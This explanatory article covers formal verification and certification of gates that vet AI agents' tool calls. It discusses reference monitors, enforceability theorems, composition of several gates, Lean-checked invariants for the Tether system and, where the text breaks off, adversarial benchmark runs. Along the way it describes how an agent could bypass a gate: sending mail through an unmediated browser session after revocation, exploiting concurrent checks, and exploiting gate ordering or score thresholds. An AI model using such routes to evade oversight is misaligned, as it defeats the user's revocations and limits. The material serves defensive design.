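# Formal verification and certification of gates on AI actions

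## What a gate on AI actions is, and what it means to verify or certify one

An admissibility gate is software that decides whether an action proposed by an AI system may take effect. These systems are agents, which are programs built around a language model that can call tools to send email, move money, edit files or operate machines. The gate sits between the model and the tools, and it can allow a proposed action, block it, or replace it with a different one. Its policy is the set of machine-readable rules for these decisions, and its policy engine is the program inside the gate that applies them.

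Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers a simple case. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. Its policy has three rules. It must never email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list. It must never transfer more than a set total to any one recipient in a day. And once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing further. This is a modest policy for an assistant with access to a bank account, but it already contains most of the difficulties.

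### From a proposed action to an effect

Suppose a user types "pay the plumber what I owe him". The model turns the request into a goal, the goal into a plan (find the invoice, look up the account, pay), and the plan into a call to the transfer tool with an account number and an amount. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this sequence and point out that the final operation may differ materially from the original request. For example, a sound plan can still lead to a call with the wrong account number. They therefore require a decision on the finished action, with every relevant value fixed. A decision on a plan is not enough, nor is a decision on a transfer whose recipient the agent will choose later. If anything relevant changes after the decision, the changed action needs a new decision.

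The gate therefore has to be at the execution boundary, the last point at which it can still refuse a proposed action before the action changes anything outside the AI system. For the assistant, this boundary is directly in front of the bank's and the mail server's interfaces. Checking the plan is too early because the details can still change, and once a payment appears on the bank statement, it is too late to refuse it. Wu and colleagues define the boundary only for declared kinds of action and declared routes to them. No definition can establish whether a particular installation also has undeclared routes.

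### The reference monitor

The idea is more than fifty years old. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but any of them might write a program to break its controls. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported an expert panel's proposal to build the defence around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user is authorised to do.

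A gate on AI actions uses the same design, with a language model in place of the untrusted program and a tool call in place of the reference. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) borrows this design explicitly. Its monitor suspends each tool call, works out the state the call would produce, and evaluates the policy on that state. If the state complies, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor blocks the call and returns feedback to the agent, which can then try something else.

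Anderson required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to analyse completely.

Because the check must always run, Anderson argues, any program exempt from it is part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards as the monitor. Computer scientists now call this apparatus the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It is usually much larger than the gate. For the assistant, it includes the policy engine, the clock, the record of past transfers, the operating system and whatever program holds the banking password.

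Saltzer and Schroeder, in their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the same demand complete mediation. For a gate, it means that every action of the governed kind passes through the gate, with no other route to the same effect. They also warn against remembering the result of an earlier check, since someone may have changed the permissions in the meantime. A gate that looks up the user's permission at nine and keeps the answer would break the rule about revoked access by still letting email out at eleven if the user withdrew the permission at ten.

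Tamper-resistance needs little argument. If the agent can edit the file that holds the policy, the policy protects nobody.

Ordinary systems of the time failed the requirement of smallness most plainly. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, counts a mechanism as "small enough" if someone can prove it correct. His example of failure is GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to analyse completely. Nor was the system safe from tampering, since several teams had already broken in. A policy engine that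 compares numbers can be small in Anderson's sense, but a language model that the gate consulted about the contents of an email would not be.

Anderson also stated that the concept assumes that the system can identify its users, that guards and locks protect the equipment, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. Work on agents makes further assumptions. Solko-Breslin and colleagues, for example, assume that an attacker cannot bypass or disable the monitor or change the policy. This assumption is normal in a paper about something else, but it takes two of Anderson's three requirements as given, and anyone who installs such a monitor still has to meet them.

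### One transfer through the gate

Let the cap be 500 euros per recipient per day, and let the gate's record show 320 euros sent to the plumber's account today. The agent proposes a transfer of 150. In Ray's formulation the gate keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day, and tests whether

*spent + v ≤ c*,

where *spent* is the counter, *v* the proposed amount and *c* the cap. Here 320 + 150 = 470, which is within 500. The gate also checks that the user has not revoked access. The rule about personal data concerns only email and has no bearing. The gate allows the transfer, the money moves, and the counter goes to 470.

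An hour later the agent proposes another transfer of 40 to the same account. The gate blocks it because 470 + 40 = 510, which exceeds the limit of 500. The counter stays at 470 because Ray's gate bases its decisions only on actions that took effect. A transfer of 30 would bring the total to exactly 500 and pass. The gate might even replace the 40 with 30, though the user or the plumber may not want a part payment. A new counter starts from zero the next day.

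The sum is trivial, but getting reliable inputs is harder. The 320 has to match what the bank sent, and the date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot set. Ray stipulates a trusted clock. Given these inputs, a program can check both the cap and revocation exactly.

A gate can't detect personal data by comparing numbers. Suppose the agent wants to email the plumber, who is not on the approved list, a description of the leak that gives the user's address and mentions that she will be in hospital on Thursday. To decide whether the text contains personal data, the gate has to rely on a judge, which is a classifier, often a language model, that gives a fallible answer to a question of meaning. If that answer is wrong, the policy engine can still apply the rule correctly to it.

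### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish two senses in which a product can be correct. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification means checking whether the product "was realized right", that is, whether it conforms to its specification. Validation means checking whether it was the right product, one that does what the customer intended where the customer will use it.

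The specification caps the total paid to each account number at 500 euros per day. Verifying the policy engine means showing that it never allows a transfer that would take an account's total for the day past 500 euros. If the plumber has two accounts, the assistant can pay him 1,000 euros in a day while the policy engine still meets its specification. If the user meant 500 euros per person, the specification is wrong, and further verification of the program against it will not reveal the error.

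NASA accepts four methods of verification: test, analysis, inspection and demonstration. Formal verification is narrower. It means a mathematical proof, or an exhaustive check, that a model or program has a stated property. The difference matters for a gate because the property is a negative one: certain things must never happen. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that such a requirement is hard to prove, since one has to show that one has anticipated every possible threat. Testing by attack doesn't close the gap. Anderson discusses the "tiger teams" that tried to break into computers of the period: a team that gets in has found a flaw, while a team that fails leaves the security of the system unknown. (He adds that no known team had failed.)

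The cap by itself is easy to prove. The counter starts at zero, which is below the cap. The gate allows a transfer only if the new total is at most *c*, and a blocked transfer leaves the counter unchanged. So if the counter is within the cap before a decision, it is within the cap afterward, and by induction it always is. This short proof covers every possible sequence of proposals, including any a hostile agent might devise, which no number of test transfers could do. However, the proof is about the counter, so it applies to the user's money only if the counter matches the total transferred.

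Certification differs from verification in that it requires another party. An authorised body must find, from independently reviewed evidence, that a system meets a standard for a stated use. NASA describes certification as an audit that presents the evidence from verification and other activities to a certifying authority. The finding applies to a specific item. For example, EASA, the European aviation safety agency, lets an applicant depart from the recognised software standards only if it approves the alternative for the product or article concerned (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*).

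The security literature has used "certify" more loosely. Anderson takes it to mean "be convinced", and asks for a proof that the model of the system is secure and a demonstration that the real system corresponds to the model. For Saltzer and Schroeder, it means checking the accuracy, correctness and completeness of a protection mechanism. Neither definition mentions an outside body. Ray uses "certified" for enforcement that is correct relative to facts assumed to be right, or for a statistical limit on risk under stated assumptions. This usage is acceptable, and he is open about it. But "certified" in the title of a paper on gates does not imply that an authority has examined anything, as a reader from aviation might expect.

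### Five claims in one

Someone who calls a gate safe may be making any of five claims, and is usually making all of them:

1. The policy expresses what the people concerned mean.
2. The policy engine applies the policy correctly.
3. The facts the engine relies on are true.
4. Every relevant action passes through the gate.
5. Refusing an action leaves the system safe.

These five are independent. For each one, the assistant supplies a case in which that one fails and the other four hold.

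The case of the plumber with two accounts is a failure of the policy. The engine fails if a programmer writes *spent ≤ c* where the rule requires *spent + v ≤ c*, because a transfer of 5,000 then passes when the counter reads 470. A failure of fact occurs if the bank has sent the plumber 450 euros today but the gate's record reads 320, because a payment of 130 has not yet reached it. The gate correctly applies the rule to its record and allows a transfer of 150, which brings the plumber's total to 600. A failure of mediation can occur if the assistant has a web browser as well as its two tools. After the user revokes access, the assistant opens her webmail page, where she is still logged in, and sends a message from there. The gate has made no error, because the message never passed through it.

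People are most inclined to skip checking that refusal is safe, perhaps because in computer security it so often is. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that a system refuse access by default, because a wrongful refusal is a safe mistake that somebody will quickly notice. That is sensible advice for files, but blocking an action can cause harm. Suppose the assistant emails the plumber that the last 40 euros are on their way, then proposes the transfer, and the gate blocks it. The assistant has broken no rule, but the plumber has been promised money that isn't coming. Where the agent controls a moving machine, the harm may be physical. The gate then needs a fallback, a specific thing the system does instead of the refused action, and the fallback needs its own evidence of safety.

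Ray deliberately leaves the harm a refusal can cause out of his main theorem about exact enforcement. In his model a blocked action becomes a step with no external effect, so a block can never turn a compliant history into a violation. Delays, retries and changes in the agent's later behaviour belong to a separate model. This simplification is reasonable for studying which rules a gate can enforce at all, but it does not support the claim that refusing is harmless in a given deployment.

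A proof of one claim therefore does not prove the others. Wu and colleagues give a short argument that permission issued for one action cannot be used, at the interface they specify, to carry out a different one. If the gate approves paying the plumber 150 euros, for example, nobody can use that approval to pay someone else. They also list what their specification does not establish: that the system has understood the human's intent, that the evidence is true, that mediation is complete, that the tool faithfully does what the gate approved, or that the outcome is right. A reduced "safe mode", if there is one, needs its own specification. They treat nearly everything on the five-part list, except the engine's own work, as an assumption about the deployment.

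The claims also call for different evidence. Researchers have produced machine-checked proofs of policy engines. Evaluators can estimate a judge's reliability from its errors on examples, but they have to learn what the user meant from the user. Complete mediation depends on the tools, passwords and network connections in a particular installation, so an inspector has to examine that installation. A proof of the engine is still valuable, but it shows only that the decision will be correct if the policy is right, the facts are true and the action reaches the gate.

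## Which rules a gate can enforce

A gate that is given true facts can enforce the transfer cap and the revocation rule exactly. Other rules that sound just as reasonable have a form that no gate can enforce, however carefully its policy engine is written. Two examples are "A confirmation must eventually follow every payment" and "The assistant's emails to the plumber must not depend on the user's medical appointments."

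### Traces and bad prefixes

A trace is a sequence of actions in the order they take effect, and it may go on forever. A prefix of a trace is everything up to some point in it. Ray treats an action as a type together with its data, so transfers of 150 and 151 euros are different actions. He defines a policy as the set of infinite traces that it permits.

A bad prefix is a finite sequence of actions that no continuation can make compliant. Under the cap of 500 euros a day, sending the plumber 320 euros and then another 200 on the same day is a bad prefix, because the assistant has sent 520 euros and no later action can lower that total. A safety property is a policy for which every violating trace has a bad prefix. Each violation therefore happens at a definite step, and a gate can prevent it by refusing that step.

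"Safety" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a rule protects anyone. For example, "Never send an email containing the letter q" is a safety property. "The assistant must eventually pay the plumber" is instead a liveness property, because any finite sequence of actions can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. However long the plumber has waited, the payment could still come next.

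### Schneider's theorem

Schneider concluded in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if all it does is watch a program's steps and terminate the program when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and reference monitors are mechanisms of this type.

The monitor observes a single execution, so whether an execution satisfies the policy must depend on that execution alone. The monitor also can't see future steps. If the steps so far violate the policy, it has to stop the program even if later steps would have corrected the violation, because the program might halt before reaching them. Finally, the monitor must make any rejection after finitely many steps. A policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

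One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. A monitor for this rule needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and once it enters the second, it refuses every send. The assistant's revocation rule works the same way, with the user's revocation in place of the file read.

A monitor can't enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody may wait more than thirty seconds for a resource has bad prefixes, those in which somebody has waited longer, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is thirty execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program. Basin (2012) refined Schneider's setting by distinguishing the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A gate can only observe the passage of time, so it can't make the assistant answer its user within a minute.

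### Rules about what might have happened

Non-interference requires that what an outsider can observe does not depend on a secret. It fails Schneider's first condition because it cannot be checked one execution at a time.

Suppose the user's diary shows either that she is in hospital on Thursday or that she is free, and the assistant emails the plumber to propose a day. One version of the assistant always proposes Tuesday. Another proposes Tuesday if she is in hospital on Thursday, and Thursday if she is free. A plumber who knows how the second version works can tell from its email whether she is in hospital on Thursday, while the first version's email reveals nothing about her diary. But both versions can produce the trace "diary shows hospital, email proposes Tuesday". A gate that has only this trace must make the same decision for both versions, and that decision is wrong for one of them.

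Blocking can even create a leak. Suppose an assistant may propose either Tuesday or Thursday whatever the diary shows, so its email reveals nothing about the diary. If a gate blocks "Thursday" when the diary's owner is in hospital and "Tuesday" when she is free, the remaining traces are exactly those of an assistant whose choice of day reveals whether she is in hospital. By contrast, as Schneider points out, ruling out executions never causes a violation of a safety property.

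A gate can enforce a stricter safety property that guarantees there is no leak, such as "send no email after reading the diary". This rule also blocks every harmless email the assistant would have written after reading the diary, including a reply about the plumber's invoice.

### What a small kernel can guarantee

In computer security, a kernel is a small component that guarantees the security of the system around it. Rushby (1989), in *Kernels for Safety?*, asked whether the same structure could guarantee safety in the ordinary sense. He concluded that it can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission, which are faults of doing something one should not rather than failing to do something one should, will not occur.

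The kernel controls which operations the rest of the software can carry out, even when that software malfunctions. The practical advantage, according to Wika and Knight's *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, is that engineers can verify properties of a small kernel rather than of large application programs. This advantage is greater for an AI agent, because its application software includes a language model that nobody knows how to verify.

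Rushby's argument also shows the limit of a kernel, which can guarantee that the assistant never sends the plumber more than 500 euros a day, but not that the plumber gets paid, since that depends on the model, the invoice and the bank. Likewise, if a controller fails to shut down an overheating reactor (a fault of omission), a gate that only refuses commands can't issue the missing one. Schneider notes that Rushby had already placed the boundary of what can be enforced between safety and liveness, though informally and only for sequences of the kernel's own functions. Schneider's version covers any steps that a monitor can observe, so it also applies to a gate on tool calls, even if the gate isn't part of an operating system.

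### Holding actions back

A gate could comply with almost any safety property by blocking everything. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker rule this out by requiring a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if what takes effect always complies with the policy, and transparent if it preserves behaviour that already complies.

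A 2005 paper on edit automata showed that Schneider's limit holds only because his monitors can do nothing except halt the program. Edit automata can also suppress or insert actions. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as though the actions had gone through, then release them once the series complies.

An edit automaton can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, such as the rule that a session in which anything happens must eventually include an audit. This isn't a safety property because the audit could always come later. The automaton holds back every action until the program runs the audit, then releases the whole batch. If the audit never comes, nothing takes effect, and an empty session complies. The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties, in which an infinite trace complies exactly when infinitely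 many of its prefixes do. At each compliant prefix, the automaton can release what it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions, which allow accounts to be out of balance partway through as long as they balance at the end.

A monitor cannot always pretend to perform an action while it decides whether to allow it. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a monitor that pretends to send an email, then waits to see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to send it. No reply will come, because the email was never sent. A tool-using agent constantly needs the result of one action before it can choose the next.

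### Ray's theorem

The gate in Ray's model has no buffer, and an action cannot be undone once it is allowed. Transparency therefore requires that, if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, every one passes unaltered at the step where the agent proposes it.

Ray's theorem assumes that the gate receives correct answers to the predicates it queries. Under that assumption, a deterministic gate can enforce a non-empty policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory model can recognise its good prefixes, which are the finite sequences that contain no violation yet. The memory model consists of a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data such as a user's identity, and counters, including one for each key, such as each recipient. The policy must be non-empty because no gate could comply with a policy that permits no trace at all.

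One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate runs the recogniser alongside the agent. If a proposed action would take the recogniser into a bad state, the gate refuses the action and leaves the recogniser's state unchanged. Otherwise, it allows the action and updates the recogniser.

The other half is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a gate enforces a policy that is not a safety property. Then some trace violates the policy although each of its prefixes has a compliant continuation. Suppose the agent proposes this trace one action at a time. At every step, the history and the proposed action match those of some compliant trace, in which a transparent gate must allow the action. A deterministic gate makes the same decision on the same inputs, so it allows the action here too. By induction, it allows the entire violating trace. As for memory, the sequences that the gate passes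 unaltered are exactly the good prefixes, so the gate is a recogniser for them.

The published proof needs a small repair. Ray defines a run as safe when it contains no bad prefix, but the violating trace in this proof has no bad prefix, since each of its prefixes has a compliant continuation. Under a literal reading of the definition, a gate that allows everything would be sound for such a policy. The proof works if soundness instead requires infinite runs to comply with the policy itself. For safety properties the two definitions agree on infinite runs, so the repair doesn't change the recipe for building gates.

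Ray also shows that a gate cannot enforce more policies by making random decisions or replacing actions. A gate with an ordinary computer's memory can enforce more policies, but only because the requirement is weaker: a program, rather than just registers and counters, must be able to decide whether a given prefix is good.

The gate also has to receive the relevant part of the history. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, proves that a monitor can answer exactly only if any two histories that look the same to it require the same answer. If the record omits account numbers, for example, the gate can't distinguish paying the plumber 320 euros and then another 200 from paying the plumber 320 and then an electrician 200, however much memory it has. The cap forbids the first sequence and permits the second, so the gate can't enforce it exactly.

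### Payments and confirmations

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. When the agent proposes a payment, it may be about to confirm, and the whole sequence would then comply, so transparency requires the gate to allow the payment. If the agent then sends unrelated emails forever and never confirms, it breaks the rule, and after that first payment there is no step at which refusing an action would have prevented the violation. Refusing the payment would have been sound, but it would also have blocked every agent that was going to confirm.

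An edit automaton can enforce this rule by holding each payment back until the agent confirms it. If the confirmation is a message that the agent writes itself, this works but delays the payment. It doesn't work if the confirmation is the plumber's receipt, because the plumber issues a receipt only after being paid, so the automaton never releases the payment.

Overlapping payments create a further problem if each needs its own confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues discuss the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. With two or more resources, this rule is no longer a renewal property, because the program can always open another resource before closing the one still open. It eventually closes each resource, but there may be no moment when all of them are closed. Similarly, a new payment can always start before the previous one is confirmed, so there may be no moment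 when every payment has been confirmed.

A designer who wants a plain gate has to change the rule. Schneider describes a policy for electronic commerce under which a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver the service. The corresponding rule for the assistant is "after a payment, allow nothing until the confirmation". This is a safety property, and a gate with two states can enforce it. The agent may still stop without confirming, but it has to confirm before it can do anything else.

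### Analysing a policy in advance

Finding out what a policy forbids before installing it is a separate task from enforcing it. Ray considers one of the simplest checks, whether a policy ever forbids anything. A policy that can never block an action is probably a mistake, and its author would want to know before installing it.

No algorithm can decide even whether a policy forbids anything, for every policy whose memory includes two counters that it can raise, lower and test for zero. The proof uses two-counter machines, which are programs with three kinds of instruction: add one to a counter; jump to one line if a counter is zero, and otherwise subtract one and jump to another; and halt. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it halts. Ray turns any such program into a policy. The policy's memory holds the current line and the two counters, each "tick" action executes one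 instruction, and the halt line is the bad state. The policy forbids something exactly if the program halts, so an algorithm that could check every such policy could also decide whether every such program halts.

The gate can enforce the policy despite this result, because it executes one instruction per action and blocks the action that would reach the halt line. The result means that no single method can analyze every policy with two such counters, though particular policies may still be analyzable.

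Ray then gives a restricted class of policies for which a checking method exists. In this class, counters only go up, by a fixed amount or an amount given in the action. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. In the per-recipient part of the policy, an action that names a recipient can read or change only that recipient's counters. No part of a policy can use information from another part. For these policies the check is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, though the running time may grow exponentially.

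The transfer cap belongs to this class. Its counter for the plumber could in principle take any value, but since it never goes down, all values above 500 are equivalent. The analysis can therefore replace a value *n* by

*min(n, 501)*,

which leaves 502 values, from 0 to 501. It treats proposed amounts in the same way, so that a transfer of 5,000 becomes one of 501. With 470 on the counter, the true total would be 5,470 and the abbreviated one 971. Both exceed 500, so the verdict is the same. Amounts up to 500, such as the earlier transfers of 30 and 40, keep their exact values, so the verdicts on them do not change. Starting from zero, the search finds a bad prefix at once, in a single transfer of 501, so the cap does forbid something.

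Checking one representative recipient gives an exact answer for all of them, because any sequence of transfers that breaks the cap breaks it for some particular recipient, and the transfers to that recipient alone also break it. Checking 10,000 recipients together would involve 502 to the power of 10,000 combinations of counter values, far too many to search. Days need no special treatment, since each has its own counter and no counter ever has to return to zero. Revocation is simpler and needs only one flag in the policy. Sending after the user has set that flag leads to the bad state.

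Small changes to the cap take it outside this class. A rolling 24-hour limit would need to subtract payments once they are more than 24 hours old. "Refunds may never exceed payments" compares two counters, and the difference between two rising counters behaves like a single counter that can fall. A gate can still enforce both rules, but Ray's guarantee that rules can be analysed in advance doesn't cover them. That guarantee depends on a written proof. Ray's accompanying program compares the full and abbreviated versions exhaustively for caps up to three and checks sequences of up to five actions. He describes it as a regression check rather than a mechanised proof.

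### Several gates at once

Real deployments tend to have more than one gate. Schneider showed that monitors used in tandem enforce the conjunction of their policies, so one gate can apply the cap and another the revocation rule, and an action goes ahead only if both allow it. His result assumes that the monitors only stop actions and that each receives an accurate record of what has happened. Gates that keep their own records or correct actions can fail in combination even when each works properly alone.

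Suppose the gate that applies the cap raises its counter from 320 to 470 as soon as it approves a transfer of 150. A second gate then refuses the transfer because the user hasn't approved it, so no money moves. When the user later approves a payment of 100 to the same account, the first gate blocks it because its counter would reach 570, although the true total would be only 420.

Ferrando describes a more drastic case of mistaking an attempt for an effect. If a monitor enters a permanent violation state when it sees an unapproved request, it stays there even if the system blocked the request. A system that blocks whenever any monitor reports a violation will then block everything. Resetting the monitor after each refusal doesn't always work, because the reset may also erase an approval or a revocation that still matters. Ferrando instead proposes a gate that checks the current request against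 the effects that actually occurred, with a separate audit monitor to record the attempts. His proof that such a gate prevents every unsafe effect assumes, among other things, that checks and effects take place one after another. If transfers of 150 and 100 are checked at the same time while the counter is at 320, each fits under the cap, but together they bring the total to 570, which exceeds it.

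Gates that correct actions cause a different problem. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies a purchasing agent with three gates, which check its authority, its budget and the evidence behind its orders. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the agent orders 100 units at a recorded price of 4 euros each, and its limit is 500 euros per order. The authority gate allows the order because it totals 400 euros. The evidence gate finds that the recorded price is corrupt and replaces it with the correct one, 6 euros. The order that goes out totals 600 euros, which is over the limit and which the authority gate never approved.

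Besanson's remedy is to recalculate everything that depends on the correction, then run every gate again on the corrected action. He argues that this is sound under stated assumptions, including that the corrections eventually stop and that nothing relevant changes between the final check and execution.

If two gates can make corrections, their sequence also matters. Suppose the agent orders 150 units and the budget gate reduces any order above 500 euros. If the evidence gate goes first, it corrects the price from 4 to 6 euros, which makes the order worth 900 euros, and the budget gate cuts it to 83 units for 498 euros. If the budget gate goes first, it uses the corrupt price of 4 euros and cuts the order to 125 units. The price correction then raises the order's value to 750 euros. A final check would block this order, but the company would then receive nothing instead of 83 units. Besanson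 tested both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86. The grid is artificial, so this proportion doesn't estimate how often the results would differ in practice, but even one difference makes the sequence part of the policy. He recommends that operators specify the sequence and keep it under version control.

Some designs add up the gates' scores instead of requiring every gate to approve. With three gates that each score 0 or 1 and a threshold of 2, an action passes with two approvals even if the third gate refuses it, so an email could go out after the user has revoked access. A threshold of 2.5 would prevent this. For weighted scores in general, Besanson shows that a vetoed action can pass exactly when the threshold is no higher than the sum of all the weights except the smallest.

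## Proving the policy engine and the policy correct

Ray's theorem assumes the gate works as designed, so it doesn't cover a gate whose programmer wrote *spent ≤ c* instead of *spent + v ≤ c*. Somebody still has to show that the policy engine correctly applies whatever policy it receives, and that the policy prevents what its author wanted to prevent. The second is hard to check by reading once a policy has more than a few rules.

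### Model checking, solvers and interactive proof

A model checker explores every state that a finite design can reach. If the transfer cap is modeled in whole euros for one recipient on one day, each state consists of the counter and a revocation flag. The checker starts with the counter at zero and access granted, tries every proposal from every state it reaches, and stops when it finds no new states. A correct design reaches 1,002 states (501 counter values, each with access granted or revoked), and the counter is at most 500 in all of them. If the design contains the programmer's error, the checker finds and reports a transfer that takes the counter past 500.

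This search is exhaustive only for the finite description. Showing that one recipient can stand for 10,000 takes a separate argument, and showing that the running program behaves like the design takes another. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) points out that automated methods of this kind also work only for particular properties or for state spaces small enough to search.

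A solver works on formulas and doesn't have to visit states one at a time. To compare the programmer's rule with the correct one, an analyst asks it for values of *spent* and *v* such that

*spent ≤ 500 and spent + v > 500*.

The solver might return 470 and 5,000, a transfer that the faulty rule allows and the correct rule blocks. If it reports that no such values exist, the faulty rule allows nothing that the correct one blocks, and repeating the check with the rules swapped shows whether they are equivalent. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing authorisation policies, supports this analysis for whole sets of rules. The paper that introduced it, *Cedar: A New Language* (2024), gives the example of checking that a tidied-up policy grants the same permissions as the old one. The translation from policy to formula is sound and complete, so the solver reports every real difference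 and no false ones.

That answer depends on the solver and the translation being correct. It also covers only one request at a time, so it can't show that a day's transfers stay under the cap without an additional argument about sequences of requests.

Interactive proof handles sequences of any length. A person, or increasingly a language model, writes the argument, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. The induction showing that the cap's counter stays within its limit is a very short argument of this kind. Several recent projects on agents use Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Its small kernel checks the finished proofs.

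Even a perfect Lean proof applies only to the definitions someone wrote. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates the derivations that Lean has checked from the assumptions needed to apply them to a deployed system. Anyone relying on such a theorem has to trust Lean's kernel, the definitions and those assumptions. *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, gives reviewers more useful information than the word "verified" would. Its appendix sets out which theorems Lean checked and which remain proofs on paper. It also refers to a list of ten modelling differences and to specification mistakes that the team found only when writing the proofs in Lean.

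### A report that becomes sensitive

The most developed example for AI agents is *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. It describes a gate for agents that work by typing commands into a Linux terminal. The policies are about where data goes, so the gate attaches a security label to every file and updates the labels as data moves.

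In their example, a company keeps its inventory in one file and a harmless status report in another. The agent may upload reports to GitHub, an outside site, but the inventory must not go there. The labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. At the start the inventory is Sensitive and the report is Public. The agent proposes three commands:

1. Upload the report to GitHub.
2. Copy the inventory over the report.
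3. Upload the report to GitHub.

Write *σ(f)* for the label of file *f*, and *a ⊑ b* when label *a* is no higher than label *b*. In a simplified policy, the rule allows an upload of *f* to the outside site only if *σ(f) ⊑ Public*. At step 1 the report is Public, so Tether allows the upload, which changes no labels. No rule in this simplified policy restricts copying, so Tether also allows step 2, and the report takes on the label of its new contents:

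*σ(report) = σ(inventory) = Sensitive*.

Step 3 repeats the command from step 1 exactly, but *σ(report)* is now Sensitive, which is not at or below Public, so Tether blocks the upload.

A gate that looked only at the text of each command would have to give steps 1 and 3 the same answer, so by Ferrando's condition it couldn't enforce this rule exactly. Copying the inventory through any number of temporary files makes no difference to Tether, because each copy passes the label on. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, an Amazon tool that checks rules against a log of past events. There, each chain of copies needs its own pattern. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* steps, a policy author needs

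*m + m² + … + mᵏ*

patterns, which comes to 120 for three kinds of action and four steps. Labels do the work with one rule.

Tether also keeps a label for the agent's context, which is everything the agent has seen so far. Copying a file doesn't raise this label because the agent hasn't seen the contents. Displaying the inventory raises it to Sensitive, and no action in the published system can lower it again. Under the fuller version of the upload rule, which also checks the context, an agent that has displayed the inventory can't send GitHub even an untouched public report for the rest of the run. But the user in the example wanted the agent to be able to read the inventory for local checks and still upload reports. Even running a script that reads the inventory and prints only "12 rows" counts as displaying it, because Tether doesn't measure how much of a file ends up in a program's output.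 An action for lowering labels would be easy to add, according to Sistla and colleagues, but it would be harder to decide when to use it.

### What Lean checked

Sistla and colleagues proved four general theorems about their policy language. Adding permissive rules to a policy can't override a rule that denies an action. Nothing can override a required policy. The order of the rules makes no difference. A refused action leaves the gate's record of labels and privileges unchanged.

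The theorem about required policies follows almost directly from how the language combines them. A policy *Π* with local rules and required policies *Π₁, …, Πₙ* allows an action only if

*Π_local allows it, and Π₁ allows it, and … and Πₙ allows it*.

This condition fails if any required policy denies the action, whatever the local rules contain. Within one Tether policy, the theorem about refused actions rules out the error where one gate raises its counter for a transfer that another gate then refuses. All parts of the policy share one state, which changes only after the combined decision.

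These theorems hold for every policy in the language, including useless ones. A policy that has no rules and allows everything by default satisfies all four. To show that a particular policy is good, its author also has to state what it should guarantee and prove that it does.

For their experiments, Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules: seven on secrets and the integrity of files, six on protected system files, ten on network traffic and one on raising privileges. They then proved seven invariants, which are statements that remain true however long the agent runs:

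- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided it held none at the start.
- Secret data goes only to local hosts, and Sensitive data only to local hosts and the application's own services.
- An agent that has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data can't raise its privileges.
- Nor can it change protected files, apart from cache files.
- Protected system files stay as they are, apart from listed exemptions.
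- No data goes to a host on the blocklist.
- If the task has a list of permitted hosts, network traffic goes only to those, to local hosts and to the application's services.

The proofs proceed by induction on the agent's actions. For the invariant about Secret data, let *T* be the label of the context, and suppose it starts no higher than Sensitive. Only reading a resource or receiving data from the network can raise *T*, and each replaces it with the higher of *T* and the resource's label. The policy denies both actions when the resource is Secret. So after any allowed action, *T* is still no higher than Sensitive and never becomes Secret. The rest of the proof takes more work, because it has to show that each resource's label is at least as high as the label of the data it contains. Otherwise the contents of a Secret file could end up in a file with a lower label, where the agent could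 read them.

A language model wrote these proofs, but Lean's kernel rejects any invalid proof. When the model can't find a proof, it searches for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant. If it finds neither, the question of whether the invariant holds remains open.

The invariants' guarantees depend on lists and labels that a person has to supply. By default, the blocklist is empty and the list of permitted hosts admits every host, so the last two invariants rule out nothing until someone fills in the lists. The policy also lets Internal data go to any permitted host, so if someone mislabels a Secret file as Internal, the agent can upload it even though every theorem still holds.

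### Blocking 344 attacks out of 344

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has over 340 software-engineering tasks in ten environments. The agent does only its main task in benign runs and also pursues a harmful side task in adversarial runs.

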